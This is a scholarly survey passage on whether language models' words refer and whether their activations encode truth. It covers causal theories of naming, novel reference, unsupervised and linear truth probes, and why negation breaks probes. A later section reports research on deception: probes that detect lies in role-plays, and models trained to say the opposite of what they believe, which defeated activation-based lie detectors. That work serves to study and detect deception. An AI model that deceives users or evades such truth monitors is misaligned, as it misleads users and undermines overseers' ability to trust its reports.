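Whether a system's words refer to anything is a separate question from whether its internal states represent anything. The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page of a biography refers to the poet, although nothing inside the photocopier represents him. A frog has internal states that are about something, but it has no words. Likewise, a chatbot's words might refer even if its activations represent nothing outside the text, and its activations might represent Paris even if its word "Paris" doesn't refer to the city. If its words do refer, its sentences can be true or false.

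A speaker and a word can also refer to different things. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone sees Smith in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and says that Jones is raking the leaves. The name refers to Jones, but the speaker is talking about Smith. Most of the debate about language models concerns only their words and leaves open whether a chatbot itself refers to anything or asserts what it writes.

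Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example of Putnam's. Ants crawling through sand happen to leave tracks that spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. His message is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The tracks are not about anyone, although a passer-by could read them as English. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a chatbot's output is more like the tracks or the message.

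### Form without communicative intent

Bender and Koller, who invented the octopus on the telegraph cable, gave the best-known sceptical argument in the same paper. They used *form* for anything observable about language, such as marks on paper, bytes or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* was a relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. Their reasoning has four steps:

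1. To learn what words mean, a system must learn how they relate to what speakers intend to communicate.
2. Speakers often intend to communicate about things in the world, and a system with no perceptual contact with those things can't learn such intentions.
3. A model trained only on text has no such contact.
4. So it can't learn what words mean.

Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this argument is about what a model can learn, not about whether its words refer. To conclude that the words don't refer, a sceptic needs another premise, such as that only a system that understands words can produce meaningful ones. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) offer the photocopier as a counterexample to that premise, since it produces meaningful words without understanding them. But a chatbot, unlike a photocopier, also produces sentences that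 nobody has written before, so the comparison doesn't yet show that a chatbot's words refer.

### How names are passed on

Frege and Russell held versions of the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Luke's message is a problem for this view. Suppose he learned the name "Peano" from a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is then true of Gödel and false of Peano. If the description determined the referent, his message would be about Gödel and would be true.

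In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke proposed that a name's history determines its referent. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk about him to other people. Somebody at the far end of this chain may hear of the physicist Richard Feynman in a market place, know nothing of his theories and be unable to distinguish him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. That person can still refer to Feynman, because the chain leads back to him. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides the account into two parts:

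- Fixing: people first attach the name to something, either by naming a thing in front of them or by giving a description that it satisfies.
- Transmission: someone who hears the name can then use it for the same thing, provided they intend to use it as the person they heard it from did.

Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and says "This is a beech" has made a mistake. That person's word "beech" still refers to beeches, partly because ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees.

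Mandelkern and Linzen apply this account to language models. Training text is more than a collection of shapes because people wrote it, and their uses of "Peano" lead back to Peano. If a model trained on the sentence Luke read then produces it, the name may refer to Peano for the same reason that Luke's does, even though neither the model nor Luke can inspect the name's history.

On this view, a model that lacks experience can still refer to Peano if it belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think it likely enough to take seriously that models do belong, because chatbots use words in ordinary ways, but they do not claim to have shown it. They also imagine a person, Izzy, who has always lived in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write competent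 messages, most people would presumably accept that he belongs to the community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. Izzy is as isolated as a model trained only on text. But nobody doubts that Izzy has intentions, and this difference may matter because Kripke's account of how a name is passed on mentions an intention.

### Borrowing a name without intending to

Kripke included the intention because of cases such as this one. Someone hears the name "Napoleon", likes it and gives it to a pet aardvark. This person got the name through a chain that leads back to the emperor, but now uses it to refer to the aardvark. The main objection to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument relies on this requirement:

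1. A person or system that borrows a name refers to the name's usual bearer only by intending to use the name as others have used it.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. The familiar names in a model's output could refer to their usual bearers only by borrowing.
4. So they do not refer to their usual bearers.

Millière and Buckner credit the philosopher Gary Ostertag with this challenge, and Lederman and Mahowald count him among those who deny that text from language models is meaningful at all. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a speaker needs, at most, an implicit intention to go along with the community's usage. The required intention can't be to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, or Luke would be referring to Gödel. It also can't involve thinking about reference, because small children use names successfully. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have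 such an implicit intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it can't, and that speakers usually need more specific intentions as well. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes the thing in the window is the animal, but it is a baseball bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" refers to, even when her listeners reasonably take it another way.

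Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same dependence on intention in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could have been wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. Intention also matters for words that aren't ambiguous within one language. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English, but in Canadian English it is about footwear. They think an intention also determines which language the speaker is using.

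They agree that such intentions are usually implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the piece of sports equipment, and her intention consists in the fact that the first concept leads her to say "bat". They give several reasons why a language model has nothing comparable:

- The program that splits text into tokens does so by how often strings of characters occur, so many tokens are not units of meaning.
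- The vector for "bat" is the same for the animal and the equipment.
- The same kind of network can process images, proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for words.
- Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go together.

The point about "bat" is correct only for the vector the network starts with. Later layers take in the context, so the vector for "bat" in a text about caves can differ from the one in a text about baseball. Later layers can also combine several tokens into one unit, as Wang and Sun's networks did with two-part names. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, yet it came to track the board.

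A model with a separate state for flying bats would have Sita's intention only if that state were about bats and led the model to produce the word. Whether the state is about bats depends on the theories of content discussed earlier. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own description of implicit intentions, little more would be needed. Their case against models therefore depends partly on how particular networks work, which researchers can test.

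Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why meaningless output would be useful. When a user asks whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot answers that bats can. The user takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true. In effect, the user pretends that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and so gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call *ersatz meaning*. The user can learn something this way, as someone might from tracks in the sand that happened to spell out a true sentence.

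### Design in place of intention

Koch grants for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and therefore no intentions, but he rejects the first premise. In his view, Kripke required an intention only to exclude people who take up a name and put it to a new use. Reference depends on continuity between earlier and later uses of the name. People who already know a name keep referring to the same thing without forming an intention each time they say it, as long as they don't decide to use it differently. So continuity needs a special guarantee only when a speaker first acquires the name. Koch argues that a language model's design provides the guarantee that an intention provides for people, because developers build models to use words as the training text does. He extends the argument from names to many words for kinds.

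In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green doubts that models use words in just the same way as people, and he calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. Among other things, he points out that models learn from statistics about words, which is not obviously how people learn them. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he never claimed the mechanisms were alike, only that developers design models to continue human usage.

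Green's own argument uses J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, which is roughly the act of uttering words as words of a language. If someone says "Mbwa anabweka" knowing no Swahili except which word is the noun and which is the verb, "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual referents. Koch answers that phatic acts require intentions too, since a cough that happens to sound like "go" is not an utterance of the word. This example doesn't settle the matter, because Green could exclude the cough on the ground that grammar played no part in producing it.

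A more serious difficulty for Koch is that a chatbot can give a familiar name a new bearer, which his argument assumes it cannot do. If a user asks for a name for a pet aardvark, a chatbot may well suggest "Napoleon" and use the name for the aardvark in the rest of the conversation. Koch could reply that naming pets after emperors is part of the human usage that models continue. But then something in the conversation or in the model has to determine whether a particular "Napoleon" refers to the emperor or to the aardvark.

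Names with many bearers raise the same problem. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that a name in a system's output can refer to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the main source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer, in which case a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. The objection has force if only the training data determines what a name refers to, but Koch allows that a chatbot can also pick up a name from a user's message. The customer's use of his name could then link it to him, and the binding experiments suggest how a model might keep that name attached to the right credit score.

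The developers' purposes might also give a model's words their meaning directly. *Does ChatGPT refer? (2025)* denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but argues that the model's output can be true or false because its designers intended it to answer questions with true sentences. Lederman and Mahowald object to views of this kind by imagining two teams that build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if the same text had meaning only when it came from the second team's copy. Koch's view handles this case better, because both teams trained the model to continue the same usage.

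*Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp 2025) denies that borrowing a name requires any intention. Millière and Buckner report that Pepp relies on cases of involuntary reference and on children's use of language, and concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough. Someone who mutters a friend's name in her sleep seems to have referred to the friend without intending anything. A defender of this view can still explain why the aardvark's owner does not refer to the emperor. The owner has done more than repeat the name, by giving it a second bearer, and this act explains the failure without appeal to a missing intention.

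### New sentences and new names

If repetition is enough for single names, it still has to be shown how an entirely new sentence gets its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald call the reference of an author's own words *basic* and that of copies *derivative*. They then consider some simple programs:

- One program copies single words at random from a library. Each word still refers, because it is a copy. If the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", however, the sentence as a whole has no meaning in their view, because only luck put the words together.
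- Another program takes an existing sentence and replaces the name in it. If it produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the structure of the sentence also comes from the original.

Lederman and Mahowald think language models produce derivative meaning in a more complicated way than libraries do. A model trained on intelligible text nearly always produces intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. So both the words and the way they fit together depend on what people wrote. Their term for the view that models, like libraries, only transmit meaning is *bibliotechnism*.

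Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community whose language has the same sentences as English but gives them different meanings. A model trained on this community's writing would have the same weights as one trained on ours, so they conclude that intelligibility makes no difference to the model. But the community's writing is as intelligible to its members as English is to us, so the example doesn't test whether intelligibility matters. An externalist would expect the two models to have the same weights but their words to refer to different things, as with the two networks on Earth and Twin Earth.

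A name that the model has just invented is a harder case for bibliotechnism. Suppose a user asks for a picture made of keyboard characters, with new names for its parts. The model draws a house with two chimneys, calls the left one Zib and the right one Zob, and adds that Zib is taller. Lederman and Mahowald's *novel reference problem* can then be set out like this:

1. "Zib" seems to refer to the left chimney, because "Zib is taller" is true or false depending on the drawing.
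2. On the account given so far, the name could have derivative reference only if somebody had already used it for that chimney.
3. Nobody had, because the chimney did not exist until the model drew it.
4. So either "Zib" doesn't refer, or bibliotechnism needs another source of reference.

Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models can do this and asked what would follow, without testing how reliably they can. In a related example, they asked GPT-4 to make up a name for a historical figure without revealing who it was. It described a "Marion Starlight" who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The name apparently referred to Maximilien Robespierre.

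They looked for human intentions that might attach the new name to the chimney, and found a problem with each candidate:

| Whose intentions? | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who rate the model's answers in training | A model without this training could probably do the task too |
| Developers | The meaning shouldn't depend on which of two teams built the same model |
| The user who asks for the drawing | A random program could produce the same request by chance, and the name would seem to refer just as well |
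| The reader | A reader can also make sense of shapes that the wind leaves in sand |

They consider the reader the most promising of the four. Koch thinks a model could also, in principle, introduce a name by giving a description. For example, "Zib" might be short for "the left chimney in this drawing", whose words all have inherited meanings. This still leaves the question of what makes the name stand for the description rather than merely appear next to it. When people introduce names, their intentions make that connection.

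Lederman and Mahowald themselves answer that the model may intend "Zib" to name the left chimney. They rely on *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them, and treating the system as rational, explains its behaviour well. Attributing this intention to the model lets us predict that it will keep using "Zib" for the same chimney when it answers new questions or changes the picture. They present this as some evidence that models have intentions, and its strength depends on how plausible interpretationism is.

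According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp suggests that novel reference might depend on a capacity to have a particular object in mind, which is more basic than an intention and requires neither language nor a full propositional attitude. A model might have this capacity because of how it processes its input and its own output. If so, the word "Zib" would refer because an internal state does. Researchers could look for such a state with the methods they used for binding IDs. They would check whether the activations at "Zib" and at "the left chimney" share a component, and whether swapping it for the one that goes with the right chimney reverses the model's answers. A positive result would show that the model links the name to one part of the drawing, but whether this amounts to having the chimney in mind would still be a philosophical question.

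### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a model's words could be meaningful even if they do not refer. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, for example, although neither has a clear referent in the world. Millière and Buckner describe the proposal as an application of conceptual role theory, on which meaning comes from relations among concepts. Because people's writing reflects the relations among their concepts, a model could learn these relations from text.

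It is hard to derive truth conditions from conceptual role. Luke connects "Peano" with proving incompleteness in 1931, which fits Gödel and not Peano. If these connections fixed the truth condition of Luke's message, the message would be true, though it is false. Oscar and his double on Twin Earth connect "water" with the same other words, but their sentences are about different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill could treat conceptual role as only one part of meaning, but the other part would then have to relate words to things, which is what reference was supposed to do. Their examples also support their view less than they seem to. "There are no perpetual motion machines" is true because of facts about machines and motion, and words for machines and motion plausibly do refer.

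Logical words are the best case for the theory, because "and" doesn't name anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept for the sake of argument that the meaning of "and" consists in the rules for using it, and that a model's output follows those rules. But they argue that the rules define "and" only if the expressions on either side of it already stand for something true or false. For example, an electronic AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The gate computes "and" if we read 1 as true and 0 as false, but "or" if we swap the two, and the pattern of ones and zeros doesn't favour either reading.

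Millière and Buckner add that a text-only model lacks the links to perception and action that Block's theory requires. They also doubt that learning which words tend to follow others is the same as learning which claims support others. A model could learn that the word "thunder" often comes after "lightning" without treating either event as evidence of the other.

### Reference as a profile of uses

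Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, proposes that reference works through a *referential profile*, by which a word, a sentence or a whole discussion converges on something in the world. The profile includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes. Rhee objects to the picture of reference as a line from one word to one thing, because we never observe such a line in other people. We judge that someone is referring to Paris because they can distinguish the city in France from the one in Texas, answer further questions, accept corrections and return to the topic later.

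Language models do not have human memories or perceptions, but people's profiles leave traces in how they write. On Rhee's account, training turns these traces into numerical relations among a model's weights and activations, and the context determines which relations become active. If models refer at all, they do so derivatively, through language.

Rhee accepts that causal chains connect words with their referents, but thinks they don't explain how a speaker or model selects the relevant information. A profile might help explain why a chatbot that has been discussing Texas gives directions to Paris, Texas, rather than Paris, France, or why it doesn't confuse a customer named Muhammad with the boxer.

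It is less clear what makes a profile converge on one thing. If a name refers to whatever best fits the profile, then Luke is referring to Gödel after all. If the causal chain determines the referent, the profile explains how well someone uses a name but not what the name refers to. Kripke thought a speaker could refer to someone without several of the abilities Rhee lists, such as being able to tell Feynman from Gell-Mann.

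### Disagreements about models and about reference

Koch, Pepp, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could agree on everything that happens inside a language model and still disagree about whether its words refer. Koch assumes, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, that models have no intentions, but he thinks that design can replace them. This is a disagreement about borrowing names in general, and one could argue about it using only sleepers, children and aardvarks. Other disagreements depend on facts about models:

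| Question | What it concerns | What could help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does borrowing a name require an intention? | Reference | Judgements about cases such as the sleeper and the aardvark |
| Can conceptual roles determine truth conditions? | Meaning and reference | Cases such as Luke and Twin Earth |
| Does a model have separate states for the two kinds of bat, and do they affect which words it produces? | Models | Probes and interventions |
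| Can a model name the parts of a new drawing and use the names consistently? | Models | Tests with many drawings and follow-up questions |
| Would consistent use show that the model intends something? | The nature of intention | Arguments for and against interpretationism |

The answer to the first question determines how much the experiments matter for ordinary names. If Pepp is right, "Peano" in a chatbot's answer can already refer to Peano, whatever researchers find in the chatbot's activations. If borrowing a name's reference does require an intention, researchers would have to find a state that functions as one. An invented name has no earlier use to borrow from, so even someone who agrees with Pepp about "Peano" has to explain what connects "Zib" with the left chimney, and part of that explanation may lie inside the model.

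## Whether networks represent statements as true

If researchers did find a state that ties "Zib" to the left chimney, they would know what a model's statement about Zib is about, but not whether the model takes the statement to be true. A model presumably has to represent the proposition that Paris is in Italy in order to deny it, just as a person has to understand a claim before rejecting it. Maida and Shapiro's networks could tag the propositions that the system itself believed. Programmers don't give language models such a tag, so if a model has one, training must have produced it.

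Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for a mechanism by which the model internally tags a sentence as true or false, possibly with a level of confidence, and uses the tag to work out what to write. A successful probe is evidence that the tag exists, but showing that the model uses it requires further evidence.

### Searching without labels

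The obvious method is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false, but labels run out where people don't know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method relies on the fact that a yes–no question has exactly one right answer:

1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
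2. Run the model on both versions and save the activations at the last token. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the words themselves no longer separate the two groups.
3. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", so that the average of this sum over all the questions is as small as possible:

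[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet this condition by always assigning 0.5 to both, so the second term penalizes uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

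The method was right 71.2% of the time across ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to see whether the models would imitate them. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall (it was 82.1% before and 83.8% after), so the model's activations still carried the right answers when its output was wrong.

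The method's weakness is that properties other than truth also fit its formula. Any probe that gives 1 to one answer in each pair and 0 to the other fits perfectly, whatever property it uses to separate them. If every question came with a professor's opinion, for example, a probe that tracked the opinions would do as well as one that tracked the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes the model's knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. Some other difference could be more prominent.

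### A direction from false to true

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to labels but used very simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They worked with LLaMA-2 models of three sizes. To find which activations to study, they swapped activations between a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Activations at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model then wrote "TRUE" or "FALSE".

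A linear probe scores an activation vector by how far it lies along a direction. Marks and Tegmark got their direction by averaging the vectors for true statements and subtracting the average for false ones. In the two larger models, directions learned only from statements comparing numbers correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

Such a direction might only separate likely text from unlikely text. Negated statements help to rule this out, because the country the model is most likely to predict after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to recognize likely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones when the likely statements were often false.

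They also added the direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treats false statements as true with the confidence it normally has for true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-weight model, a direction learned from statements about cities scored 0.85 for false statements about Spanish words and 0.97 for true ones. This is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction. But a direction for likely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because truth and likelihood nearly coincide for these statements.

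### Why "not" can break a probe

Marks and Tegmark had included negations because of a result in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). That paper examined the method of Burns and colleagues and another by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained probes on labelled statements that contained no negations. According to Herrmann and Levinstein's later summary, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Some of these probes therefore did worse than guessing, which gives 50%. The model was LLaMA 30b, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

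Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain how this can happen. They approximate the activation for a statement as:

a = μ + τG + τsP

- μ is the average activation for statements on that topic.
- τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false.
- s is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one.
- G is a general truth direction, which always points from false to true.
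- P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

A toy version needs only two dimensions. Let μ be zero, G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 1.5), so that the two directions are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 1.5. If researchers train a probe only on plain statements, the average for true ones minus the average for false ones is (2, 3), which lies along the sum of G and P. The fourth column shows the scores for a probe along that sum, (1, 1.5):

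| Statement | True? | Activation | Score along G + P | Score along G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 1.5) | +3.25 | +1 |
| Paris is in Italy | No | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | Yes | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 1.5) | +1.25 | −1 |

The score for "Paris is not in Italy" is 1 × 1 + 1.5 × (−1.5) = −1.25. The probe gets every plain statement right and every negated one wrong. If P were shorter than G, the probe would get all four right, and if they were equally long, it would score both negated statements 0. Real activations are noisier, and the two directions need not be at right angles, so real probes can fall anywhere between these extremes.

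The term τs is 1 when the statement would be true without its "not", and −1 otherwise, so it is the same for "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is not in Italy". P may therefore record something about Paris and Italy that the network computes before it takes the "not" into account. Marks and Tegmark suggested one such feature, the close association between a city and its country.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from statements on six topics in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). G alone reached 0.98 on plain and negated statements together, and it also worked for German translations and for sentences with "and" or "or". A classifier based on G sorted 104 clear lies and honest answers from role-plays, such as an estate agent hiding termites, with 93.8% accuracy,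 compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. Bürger and colleagues did not intervene along these directions, so their experiments don't show that the model uses them.

### Layers, tasks and instructions

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. Their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, as in the toy model. P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth at layer 7, and G for about 10%. They were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had chosen, and G dominated by the middle layers. The pair of directions therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing, as one would expect if the model needs a few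 more layers to apply the "not".

Harder statements were a more serious problem. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions fail when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. They did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, though, so the probes may have failed on sums the models could not work out.

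The best direction also depended on the instructions. When "Is the following correct?" came before a simple fact, the best direction was almost at right angles to the one for the same fact on its own. Differently worded requests to assess a statement gave similar directions, and some probes transferred better between tasks when the prompt contained such a request. For example, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without a request, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. A model that only has to continue a text may have little need to work out whether each sentence in it is true.

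In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for correct answers on three tests, in five models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The tests were ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, the biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. They found the direction for each test by averaging the difference between the activations for the right answer and for the wrong ones over up to fifty questions. They then measured the cosine between directions, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Most of the cosines were below 0.17, and those for Llama-3.1-8B were no higher than 0.10. The highest were 0.31 for science and biology in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.30 for science and TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-2B.

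Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that models have several independent notions of a correct answer. The evidence for this is uneven. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions were nearly at right angles, yet the science direction improved accuracy on biology by 20 percentage points over the model's own choices, while the biology direction did not improve it. The biology direction came from at most 30 questions and was probably a poor estimate, which would lower the cosine even if the model used one direction for both subjects. Even a cosine of 0.30 is a substantial overlap in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, because two random directions in that space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

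The comparison with TruthfulQA is stronger because both directions worked well on their own tests. In the three smallest models, the TruthfulQA direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 40 points, while the science direction improved it by only 5 to 13. However, right answers to TruthfulQA might differ from wrong ones in style as well as in truth, and a direction for style would not transfer to science questions.

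### How a truth signal could arise

Basic training rewards a model for predicting false text as well as true text, so it is not obvious why a truth direction should develop. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that such a direction helps with prediction because falsehoods tend to occur together. Someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2% of event mentions described events that, according to the article, definitely did not happen. Two mentions from the same article were both of this kind about twice as often as chance would predict.

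To see whether this is enough, they trained a one-layer transformer on four-token sequences containing two subjects, each followed by an attribute. Each subject had one correct attribute. In 99% of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The network learned nearly all the correct attributes within 1,000 batches of training, but a linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the network began to assign a lower probability to the correct second attribute when the first was wrong.

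A simplified version of the network, which the researchers could analyze mathematically, suggests how this works:

1. The network retrieves the attribute it has memorized for the first subject.
2. It combines this with the attribute in the text in such a way that the two partly cancel if they match. A true pair therefore leaves a shorter vector than a false one.
3. A normalization step, which transformers include anyway, rescales all vectors to a standard length. After a true pair, less is left over from the cancellation, so the prediction for the second subject gets a larger share of the vector and becomes more confident.

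Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that large models may work differently, but they found a similar sensitivity in LLaMA3-8B. The model gave the correct word in a sentence about 4.5 times less probability when the sentence followed two false sentences than when it followed true ones. Adding a truth direction to the activations in layer 11 tended to raise the probability again.

In the small network, an attribute counts as true of a subject if it is the one that usually appears with that subject in the training data, so the same mechanism would mark an error as true if the error were common enough.

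### Four readings of a successful probe

A probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Italy" could be responding to any of these:

- Truth: whether the statement is true in the world.
- Acceptance: whether the model itself relies on the statement, rightly or wrongly.
- Common opinion: whether people usually say it.
- The text at hand: whether the current text or the character who is speaking treats it as true.

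For simple facts, all four normally agree. Marks and Tegmark admit their statements were too uncontroversial to separate truth from what people commonly believe. Herrmann and Levinstein think the problem is hard to avoid, because researchers need settled facts to train and test their probes, and these are also easy to verify and widely accepted. They therefore treat accuracy as only one of four standards for belief.

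The evidence is mixed on whether the surrounding text changes what a network represents as true. UnifiedQA's activations still encoded the right answers when the prompt contained wrong ones. However, Poulis and colleagues cite work by Stefan Schouten and others in which adding a premise before a statement could change whether a probe classified it as true. Role-play is a harder test, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist writes falsehoods that the character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models in such roles. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. These failures might mean that the probes track the character's beliefs, or that they respond to something unrelated to anyone's beliefs.

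To test for acceptance, researchers need models whose beliefs they know by some other means. Cooney trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed and checked the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning (*Did you lie?*, 2026). Activation-based methods had worked on models prompted to lie, and better on more capable ones, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. Another model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5, but this was partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. The stricter probe that Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts labelled some false statements as false even though the model was relying on them, so it may have been tracking truth or common opinion instead of acceptance.

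### A lighthouse with four dates

An experiment could separate the readings by giving each of them a different answer. Researchers could take several hundred real but obscure lighthouses and train a model on documents that disagree about when each was built. For one of them, the design might look like this:

| Date | Where it appears | Reading that predicts a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | Most of the training documents, as casual remarks by tourists | Common opinion |
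| 1860, the real date | A few old records in the training documents | Truth |
| 1870 | An official register that the model has learned to trust | Acceptance |
| 1880 | A story in the prompt | The text at hand |

The real date has to appear somewhere in training, because otherwise the model's activations could not encode it. The researchers would assign the dates differently for each lighthouse, so that no reading always has the earliest or latest date. They would train the probe on ordinary facts about other subjects, then apply it to "The lighthouse was built in 1850", the three other versions, and the negations of all four, both with and without a request to assess the statement.

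They would also need to establish, without using the probe, which date the model accepts. They could ask how old the lighthouse was in 1900, making clear that they are not asking about the story, and keep that lighthouse in the test only if the model answers 30 years. If it answers 20, it has adopted the story's date, so what it accepts no longer differs from what the text says.

A probe might score two of the dates highly, which would suggest that it mixes two signals. If it consistently favoured 1870, that would be good evidence that it tracks what the model accepts. Researchers could then test whether the model uses this signal by changing the activations at "The lighthouse was built in 1870" so that the probe classifies the statement as false. If the model relies on the signal, it should write "FALSE" after the sentence and also stop calculating the lighthouse's age from that date.

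## When a represented proposition counts as a belief

Suppose the lighthouse experiment succeeds, and researchers find a signal for 1870 that the model relies on. Some philosophers would say the model believes the lighthouse dates from 1870. Others would want to see how the model behaves in many more situations, and some of them would add that the researchers didn't need to look inside it. The philosophers disagree because they have different theories of what a belief is.

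### Three accounts of belief

*Representationalists* hold that to believe a proposition is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. A representation that plays this role is metaphorically said to be in the "belief box". If the signal for 1870 affected only the answer to one particular question, it would not play this role and so would not count as a belief on this view.

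*Dispositionalists* hold that a belief is a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that the key is in the chest will say so if asked, go to the chest when she needs the key, and feel surprised if the chest is empty. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel counts feelings such as surprise among these dispositions, which makes his account hard to apply to machines. He has therefore offered a substitute, "belief\*", which Chalmers describes as a version of belief designed to avoid questions about consciousness.

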